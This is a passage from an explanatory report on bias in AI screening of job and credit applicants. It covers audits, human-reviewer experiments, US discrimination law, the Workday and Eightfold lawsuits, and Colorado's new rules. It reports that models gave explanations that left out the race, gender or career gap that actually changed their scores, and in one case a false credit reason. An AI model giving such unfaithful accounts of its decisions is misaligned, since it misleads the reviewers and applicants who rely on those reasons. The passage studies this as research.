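The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, then returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across the tests, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates and women. The bias remained after the researchers removed diversity language from Meta's description, so that language did not seem to be the cause. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without a company description, so their results do not rule out similar effects in newer models.

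Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

They had more success editing the activity inside four open models. For each layer, they averaged the activity for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race, and they took the midpoint as neutral. As a model read a résumé, they moved its activity to that midpoint:

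edited activity = activity − (position along the race direction − midpoint) × race direction.

They did the same for gender. The edits usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. They also worked when a college affiliation, such as Howard or Georgetown, was the only clue to a candidate's race. The edits lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

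These edits require access to the model's internal activity, which commercial providers generally don't offer. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two racial groups and two genders, so an employer can't assume the same edits would reduce a penalty for dialect, disability or age.

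## What human reviewers do with a model's verdict

Organisations that use models to judge people often say that a person makes the final decision. Virginia Tech tells its applicants this, and many employers could say the same. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Resume Builder survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

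Job seekers value having a human make the hiring decision. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents chose between descriptions of hiring processes. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human decided after seeing AI suggestions than if AI decided alone, and 25.7 points more likely if AI screened the applicants and a human then decided. A bias audit added only 6.8 points. Respondents therefore valued the two kinds of human decision almost equally, even though a person may never read the file of an applicant whom the AI screens out.

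### Which files the reviewer sees

A recruiter who "makes the final decision" may read every file with the model's score attached, or only the files the model ranks highly. In other systems, a person steps in only when two scores disagree, as Virginia Tech's second human reader does.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for analyst jobs at the insurer, and 150 of them would do the job well. The model forwards 100 applicants to a recruiter, including 60 of the good ones. She reads those 100 files and correctly identifies all 60. The other 90 good applicants are among the 900 whose files she never opens, so the process misses 60 per cent of the good applicants however carefully she reads.

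Even a perfectly fair recruiter can't correct the model's unfairness to applicants it screens out. Say that 30 of the 150 good applicants have career gaps, like Teresa Lund, and that the model forwards 3 of those 30 and 57 of the other 120. A good applicant then has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the recruiter with a gap and a 47.5 per cent chance without one. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) compares this effect of rankings to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which prejudice prevents people from being heard at all.

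The 90 people the recruiter didn't see lose their chance at a job, but the insurer may never notice. If it has five vacancies, 60 good candidates are more than enough, and the recruiter will report that the shortlist was excellent.

A reviewer who sees only the cases where the two scorers disagree will miss the errors they share. A reviewer who reads every file could in principle catch any error, but only if the model's verdict doesn't sway her.

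### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant screened applicants in four rounds, with four minutes per round to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four all had men's names and similarly good work histories. The fifth had a work history written for a different occupation.

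In the first round, participants saw no recommendations. In the other three, they saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI but that the researchers had fixed in advance. One set of recommendations was balanced. Another favoured either White or non-White candidates, about as strongly as real embedding models favoured White candidates in a simulation. A third recommended candidates from one group only. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that favoured White candidates, and the estimated percentage of decisions in which participants chose more White than non-White candidates.

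| Recommendations | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 | – | 41 |
| Balanced | 50 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| Mostly White | 74 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
| Mostly non-White | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| White only | 100 | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| Non-White only | 0 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

Participants showed no clear racial preference when they had no advice or balanced advice. When the advice moderately favoured one group, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from it. When it favoured one group completely, they followed it 85 to 91 per cent of the time.

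They had little reason to resist, though. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't lead to worse choices, and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. The experiment shows that a biased recommendation can decide between similar candidates, but not that people would follow a model to a clearly worse one. Still, close calls are common near a cutoff, and a bias there can shut out a lot of people.

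The bias was also hard to spot from a single round. With four equal candidates, two from each group, a fair system picking two at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time. A real reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time has the same problem, because the pattern appears only when somebody counts recommendations across many vacancies.

### Experience, time and warnings

Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still influenced by them. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for high-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, choices moved by only 4 points on average when the bias matched a familiar stereotype, compared with 49 points when it went the other way, perhaps because they recognised the familiar kind of bias. Neither hiring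 experience nor knowledge of AI in hiring clearly made a difference.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar ones in bias training. Taking it first raised the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in high-paid jobs by about 13 per cent, and lowered the preference for Asian candidates in low-paid jobs by about as much. The overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was, so the evidence is too weak for employers to rely on yet. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may come from reminding people about stereotypes, which a cheaper exercise could also do.

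All participants had the same four minutes, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have helped. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) hints that it might. It compares manual searches, AI matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer lists.

Wilson and colleagues did not test a warning either. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a separate study reporting that people warned about AI error are less likely to acquire the AI's bias. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan argue that people can't adequately identify and reduce AI bias, so policies calling for a human in the loop fall short. That may be right for review as most employers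 run it, but nobody had asked the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study to look for bias. The researchers told them only that the study would compare AI recommendations with human ones and see whether the AI saved time.

### Professional recruiters

Most of these participants were not recruiters, who might be harder to sway. There is less evidence on professionals, but *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* cites research in which even experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI could end up accepting its inconsistent recommendations.

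*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but they also described using AI to define job qualifications, write interview rubrics and summarise conversations with candidates, all of which shape a decision before anyone makes it. If a model drafts the insurer's job description and adds "continuous employment history" to the requirements, a recruiter who rejects Lund for not meeting that requirement is applying the model's standard, even though she makes the decision herself.

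Many of the recruiters felt they had little choice about using AI, because managers demanded it or applicants were using it too. Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills. This could weaken review over time, since someone who has only read shortlists gets no practice at finding a good candidate in an unsorted pile. The interviews can't show how often AI changed who got a job, and the people who agreed to talk may not be typical. But they do suggest that employers can't find out how much control recruiters have just by asking them.

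### Why the model's reasons may not help

Having the model explain its verdict can help a recruiter reject a bad argument, but only if the explanation reflects what produced the verdict. Roy and colleagues compared models' decisions with their stated reasons and found that sometimes the two didn't even match.

An explanation can also be consistent with the verdict but omit what drove it, as happened with race and gender in the test by Karvonen and Marks. Keita and colleagues found something similar with salaries. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in several models but rarely changed how warm or assertive the candidate sounded in the written recommendation. The models produced the estimate and the recommendation in separate requests, so the recommendation was not an explanation of the estimate. Still, a recruiter who received both would have found little in the recommendation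 to make her question the estimate.

Suppose the model lowers Lund's score because of her fourteen-month gap, but writes that her SQL experience "appears limited to routine reporting". The recruiter checks the résumé, finds weekly delivery reports and agrees. Because the stated reason is plausible and the file partly supports it, checking it makes the recruiter more confident in a verdict that had another cause. It would be more useful to ask whether the model would have criticized the same SQL experience in someone without a gap, but the recruiter can't answer that from one file.

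Reviewers may not read a model's reasons. Recruiting News Network's *Employees aren't questioning AI advice enough* describes lending research by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants could view an explanation that might have shown whether race or gender had influenced an algorithm's decision. They were most likely to skip it when their bonuses depended on loan repayment. A recruiter paid to fill vacancies quickly has a similar reason to skip the explanation.

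Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI, though the effect often depended on the type of explanation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on parole, explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer. Telling the insurer's recruiter that the model tends to underrate people with career gaps would probably help Lund more than another paragraph about her SQL, but the insurer can give that warning only if it has tested the model for this bias.

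### Ways to organise the review

If the recruiter judges a candidate before she sees the model's score, the score can't influence her first opinion. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives some indirect support for this approach, since participants treated the groups about equally when they had no recommendations. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) cites research reporting that "cognitive forcing", steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, can reduce overreliance. *Thinking Twice* (2026) proposes a sequential process with a similar aim, but also cites work on false confirmation, the danger that an AI's second opinion will reassure someone whose first opinion was wrong.

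Judging first also leaves a useful record. If recruiters change their minds on 200 files after seeing the score, and 190 of the changes are towards the model's verdict, the insurer knows that they are deferring to the model and can check whether those changes were improvements. But someone has to read every file, which removes most of the time saving that led the insurer to buy the software.

Sampling rejected files is a faster way to check on the 900 unseen applicants. Reading a random 50 at six minutes each would take the recruiter five hours, compared with 90 hours for all 900. Since 90 of the 900 are good, she should find about five. If she does, the insurer can estimate that the model rejected about 90 good people, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 200. The insurer should mix the 50 files with the shortlisted ones and remove the scores, so that the recruiter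 can't tell which applicants the model rejected. The sample finds only about five of the 90 good applicants, so it is mainly useful as a reason to fix the model before the next vacancy. The argument for this design is mostly arithmetic, because experiments on it in hiring seem to be lacking.

There also seems to be no direct evidence that requiring written grounds helps. The insurer could ask the recruiter to cite the part of the file that supports each acceptance or rejection. She could then not use "doubts about commitment" as a ground unless she could point to something Lund did. But a busy recruiter may paste in the model's reasons, which would make the record look more careful than the decision was. The insurer could prevent this by asking for her grounds before showing her the model's output.

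### When a model with review beats people alone

A recruiter working alone with ten hours for 1,000 applications can give each one 36 seconds. If the model first cuts the pile to 100, she can give each of those six minutes. Suppose she would pick 100 people by skimming everything, and 45 of them would be good. The model's shortlist, with 60 good people, would then be better, even though it leaves out 90 other good people. People who skim also make obvious mistakes. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15 per cent, although the AI never recommended him.

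Field evidence also supports combining the two. In the two experiments in *Better Together*, finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. Any interview would probably have produced some of that gain. *Better Together* suggests that the reports may be especially useful for early-career technical jobs, where résumés reveal relatively little. In the Philippine call-centre experiment, too, recruiters made more job offers when an AI had conducted the interviews.

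Reviewers can also make a good recommendation worse. Roy and colleagues cite research finding that employees tended to leave sooner when managers had made exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations. This fits the older finding that formulas predict job performance better than experts' overall impressions do. An employer therefore shouldn't judge reviewers by how often they overrule the model, since a reviewer who never overrules it adds nothing and one who often overrules it on instinct may do harm.

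Reviewers probably help most when they correct facts. If the software has recorded Lund's five years at the freight company as one, a recruiter who opens the résumé can fix the entry and have the system score Lund again. The recruiter is much less likely to improve the result by adding ten points because Lund seems impressive.

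## Discrimination law and consumer-report law

US law usually gives a job applicant no remedy if a model misjudges her and the recruiter doesn't notice. A private employer may generally reject her because of a mistake or a whim. But it may not discriminate by race, sex, age, disability or a few other characteristics, and if it buys a report about her from another company, she may have a right to see and correct it. The main lawsuits over screening software rely on these two exceptions.

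### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. To win a sex discrimination claim, Lund would have to prove that the insurer rejected her because she is a woman. Employers rarely admit this, so courts accept indirect evidence. Typically, the applicant first shows that she was qualified and that the circumstances suggest discrimination. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and she tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. It is unclear how this process applies if nobody at the insurer meant to discriminate but the model gave her a lower score because of her first name.

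Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into law in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks how regulators have used the doctrine, sets out the three steps of a case:

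1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men. An employer could probably justify the requirement for people who load freight by hand, but not for reporting analysts.

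Three federal laws cover most cases, and the employer's defence differs somewhat between them.

| Law | Protects against discrimination by | Defence of a practice that excludes people |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Age, from 40 upwards | Based on a reasonable factor other than age |
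| Americans with Disabilities Act | Disability | Job-related and necessary, and no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem |

A disabled applicant can challenge a test that screens her out because of her disability without showing statistics for a whole group. An applicant's age claim is less certain because two federal appeals courts have held that only employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law.

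Title VII also protects majority groups. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs from these groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs. A White man could therefore bring a claim against an employer whose model favours Black candidates or women, as several models did in recent audits.

### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, and three other federal bodies adopted a rough test for disparities in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Suppose a screener advances 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20 and 15 per cent, and

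ratio = 15% ÷ 20% = 0.75.

A ratio below 0.80, or four-fifths, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. It doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may still be able to justify the screener.

A ratio above 0.80 is not a safe harbour either, because the rule ignores sample size. If the screener advances 4 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.75, but advancing one more woman would have made the rates equal. If it advances 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,700 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. Under the Guidelines, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact when they are significant in statistical and practical terms.

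The ratio of selection rates is also insensitive to differences in rejection rates when most people pass. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected about 10 per cent of Black candidates and 8 per cent of White ones. Black candidates were about a quarter more likely to be rejected, but the ratio was still about 0.98.

An employer can't always defend a biased screening tool by correcting the balance later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair overall result was no defence to a test that had excluded people at an earlier stage.

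### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. Because he sued the software vendor rather than the employers, the court first had to decide whether discrimination law covered Workday.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to proceed, as Karasik, Maatman and Schaller report in *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly delegated a traditional hiring function, rejecting applicants, to its software. Workday would not be liable as an agent if its software only applied criteria the employers had chosen, as a spreadsheet might.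 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), so the case went ahead on disparate impact.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group consists of people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation, and Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. One of Workday's tools compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and rates the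 match as strong, good, fair or low. A "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but Lin left the parties to work out where to draw the line.

Workday argued that employers could turn its AI features off and that the effects would vary between employers. Lin held that the recommendation system was still a single policy, and that the applicants could try to prove its overall effect together. Workday also objected to the size of the group, since employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin didn't accept that as a reason to withhold notice.

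People must opt in to join a collective action. Preliminary certification allows the plaintiffs to notify potential members, but the order left the parties to settle how. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the standard for preliminary certification as low. Workday can ask the court to break up the group after both sides have exchanged evidence.

The latest reported ruling, on 22 June 2026, addressed claims the plaintiffs had added under California law. Workday argued that the state's law did not cover people who lived and sought work elsewhere. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin let the claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under California law, a vendor acting as an agent can be directly liable for its part in the screening,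 even if its customers are not.

Lin also let a disability claim proceed, which alleges that the software screens out people who show indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to add it. Workday denies all the allegations. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its technology considers "only" job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions.

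Lin has found several claims plausible enough to continue, but she hasn't decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. The certification order describes skills matching and machine learning but doesn't mention a language model, and the period it covers begins two years before ChatGPT's release. Her reasoning about delegation still seems to apply to a language model that recommends which applicants an employer should shortlist.

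### The federal retreat

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. The EEOC supported Mobley early in his case, citing its guidance on AI in hiring, but later deleted that guidance. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the disparate-impact doctrine in civil rights enforcement. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, and told its field offices to close all disparate-impact investigations by 30 September 2025.

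On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional and that disparate impact should serve only to expose likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed job-related. An applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that a less discriminatory alternative would work equally well, taking cost into account.

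The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers who fear bad statistics will make decisions by race to avoid them. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination. The risk is real, but the opinion goes too far in treating even a neutral change as discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. That could deter an insurer from removing a useless requirement after discovering its effect on racial balance. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the opinion can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their screening for unintended bias.

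The opinion doesn't bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, though employers will probably use the Justice Department's arguments against them. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, so it doesn't directly address the claim that Lin certified.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* argues that employers would lose a familiar framework, but that disparate-impact claims and the use of statistics in court would continue. Private lawsuits are still an imperfect substitute for federal investigations, because a disparity shows up only in data about many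 applicants. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and often doesn't know that the employer used AI.

### State law

States can enforce their own laws. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, Illinois and New York, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which maintains that executive orders and agency memoranda cannot change laws that Congress or the states have enacted.

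California's employment regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to software that makes employment decisions or helps people make them, so a model is covered even when a recruiter makes the final decision. Employers must keep the related records for four years. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results.

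Reed Smith's *State AI Hiring Tool Regulations Filling Federal Void* explains that Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, to bar employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. Employers also may not use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups, and they must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. Reed Smith also lists practices that state rules identify as risky, including the use of tools that take a company's current workforce as the model for new candidates and tools that screen people by their availability.

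Texas chose the opposite standard in a law that took effect on the same day. The National Law Review reports that the law bans AI systems only when they are developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and that a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent. An employer using the same model in both states could therefore be liable in Illinois for a result that would not violate the Texas AI law.

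### When a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 defines a consumer report as information that a consumer reporting agency communicates about a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, for use in decisions about credit, insurance, employment and some other matters. An agency is, roughly, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others for a fee.

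If the insurer runs a model on the documents Lund sent and keeps her score of 74 for its own use, the score is probably not a consumer report, because the insurer isn't supplying it to anyone else. If the insurer instead buys a score from a vendor that also collected her social media posts, the vendor may be a consumer reporting agency. It then matters much less whether a person, a formula or a language model produced the score.

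In that case the insurer would need to tell Lund about the report and get her written permission before obtaining it. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) describes the further duties. The insurer must certify to the agency that it will follow the rules. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must send her a pre-adverse action notice with a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. It must then wait a reasonable time and, if it still rejects her, send an adverse action notice. The wait would give Lund a chance to point out that the report recorded her five years at the freight company as one year.

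In January 2026 Erin Kistler and another applicant sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI on this basis. The complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers data from social media and other online sources and sells large employers tools that rank candidates (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's scores, which rate likelihood of success from 0 to 5, lead to inferences about personality, behaviour and intelligence (Epstein Becker Green, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*). Some of the alleged labels are openly about character, such as "team player" and "introvert" (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

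The plaintiffs need to show that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold did not follow the required procedures, but not that the scores are biased or even wrong. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* gives the statutory damages as $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. One such violation for each of a million applicants would bring the total to between $100 million and $1 billion.

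Eightfold denies the allegations. It argues that it supplies software that employers use to analyse information internally, and that it neither compiles files on applicants from third-party sources nor sells reports. The dispute is partly factual. If Eightfold uses only what candidates and customers provide, its tool looks more like the insurer's own model, but if it adds data from elsewhere, the plaintiffs' comparison with a background-check company becomes much stronger. The case has moved from state to federal court. The latest reported step is a July 2026 brief supporting dismissal, which MLex summarises in *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

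### Reasons for refusing credit

Borrowers have a clearer right to an explanation than job applicants do. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the refusal was based on a consumer report, the lender must also identify the agency and tell her she can get a copy and dispute mistakes. Federal agencies, including the consumer finance regulator, said in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices.

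A lender that copied a language model's explanation into the notice could easily break this rule. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, one model often gave the reason "other", which is not specific. Another model gave a reason based on credit history that was never in the prompt, which is specific but false. The lender needs to know what actually lowered the score, and that is much easier to find out when the score comes from a formula.

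### University admissions

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US universities. The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies also issued rules against disparate impact under Title VI, but private plaintiffs have not been able to sue under them since 2001, and the Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025. A rejected applicant who finds that an essay-scoring model gives lower scores to one racial group would therefore have a weak federal claim unless she could show that the university intended to discriminate.

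In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected her life, if they connect it to her own character or abilities. They may give her credit for the determination she showed in confronting racism, but not for her race. A single overall essay score could reflect either, so a university that uses one would have to test whether the score changes when only the essay's racial cues change.

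### What the law would make of an unstable score

Suppose Lund challenges the insurer's screener as biased against women. She first has to identify the practice she is challenging. An overall score makes this fairly simple in one respect, because Title VII lets plaintiffs treat a decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated. The practice would be the use of this model, with this prompt and this cutoff, to decide who gets an interview, and she would not have to prove how much the model counted her career gap.

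Frequent changes to the screener would complicate Lund's case. If it advances 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women in a year, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. But the insurer might rewrite the prompt every three months and argue that each version is a separate practice. In a typical quarter, about 50 of 250 men and 38 of 250 women would advance, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Lund could reply that the insurer used one screening system throughout, much as the plaintiffs argued in *Mobley*.

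The insurer would then have to show that the score is job-related. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, a former chair of the EEOC, puts the test as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Agreement with the insurer's recruiters would be weak evidence of that. A study comparing scores with later performance would be stronger, but an unstable score will do worse in such a study:

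correlation of one score with performance = correlation of the average of many runs with performance × √(correlation between two runs).

If the average of many runs correlates at 0.40 with performance, and two single runs correlate at 0.50 with each other, a single score correlates at only about 0.28 with performance (0.40 × √0.50). The insurer would have to defend the single score it used rather than the average. Under the Justice Department's looser standard, a plausible link between the score and the job might be enough. Even then, Lund could argue that a verdict is arbitrary if it changes when someone runs the model again.

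If the insurer justified the score, Lund could propose an alternative, such as having the model check each qualification and adding up the results by a fixed rule. Kuncel and colleagues found that formulas predict job performance better than experts' overall judgments, which would help her, although they studied human judges. She would still need evidence that the rule would advance more women and work as well for this job.

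These discrimination claims depend on a disparity between groups. A model can give equally qualified people different answers without clearly favouring either group, as GPT-OSS-120B did with Black and White candidates in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Someone rejected by such a model may have missed an interview by chance, and discrimination law would probably not help her. A right to learn how the decision was made and to contest it would help her more, and some of the newer rules in Colorado, California and Europe provide one.

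## Rules on automated decisions about people

Most of the newer rules regulate procedure. They may let a person find out that a model was involved, correct the data or have a human review the decision, but they don't require the model to judge anyone correctly. Suppose the insurer rejects Teresa Lund after its model gives her application a 55, and a bank refuses Daniel Roth a car loan after a model rates him a high risk. Their options depend on where they live and how much of the decision a person made.

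### Colorado

Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but never put it into effect. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaces it with a narrower law about disclosure and reconsideration. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It excludes content moderation, fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering checks, so it doesn't help someone when a platform suspends their account or a fraud score blocks their payment. Insurers can follow separate rules in their insurance business, but the law still covers them as employers, so it covers Lund's application.

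The Act applies only if a system "materially influences" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The Act excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A tool is not excluded if it also produces a score, recommendation or other inference that sways the decision.

The insurer must tell Lund before it uses its model on her, though a prominent link on the application page is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe in plain language the decision and the model's part in it. It must also tell her how to find out the model's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

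None of this clearly entitles her to the reason for the low score. The statute's wording might let the insurer tell her that a recruiter considered a model's score without mentioning that her career gap had lowered it. But under the attorney general's August draft of the detailed rules, an employer would break the disclosure rule if it couldn't explain how the AI had influenced the decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. An employer that uses a language model may find it hard to give an honest explanation, since the model's stated reasons can leave out what changed the score.

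Lund can have factual errors corrected, for example if the software recorded her five years at the freight company as one. She can't demand a correction of her score of 55, because the Act exempts opinions, predictions and scores. She can also ask for human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to do the job, must consider the primary evidence (here, her résumé) and must not simply default to the model's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score.

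The insurer owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If it rejects 900 people and 200 ask for a review, it may well argue that it can't afford to do them all.

Federal law already entitles Roth to the principal reasons the bank refused him. Colorado's law also gives him a description of the model's role and the chance of a human review. The bank can use the same notice for both laws if it also meets the state's requirements.

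Neither of them can sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general usually has to give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. Lund could still bring a discrimination claim under existing state law. In such cases, the Act divides the blame between the employer and the vendor according to their relative fault, and generally voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

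### The attorney general's rules

The Act left much of the detail to the attorney general. His office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and invited comments until a hearing on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) notes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that they were still not final on 3 December.

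The most important rule, quoted by Staney, who writes about recruiting, covers any score, rank, classification or recommendation that a system produces about a person. If the employer reviews this output before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. In the rules' example, the presumption applies even to a hiring manager who studies work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees each candidate's AI score. This manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of how they reviewed the candidates, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

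The evidence can include proof that the manager independently analysed substantial information, had enough time to do so, and had the authority and expertise to disagree. An insurer that gives its recruiter 30 seconds per file would struggle to prove this. Evidence that the employer has overruled the model also counts. That makes some sense, but it could tempt an employer to overrule the model occasionally just to create such evidence, which wouldn't improve its decisions.

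The rules also set deadlines. Suppose the insurer rejects Lund on 1 February 2027 and sends its disclosure on the last permitted day, 3 March. If she asks for a human review on 5 March, the insurer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, by 19 April. Somebody else will probably have the job by then, and the Act doesn't require the insurer to keep it open. AI "may not assist" in the review.

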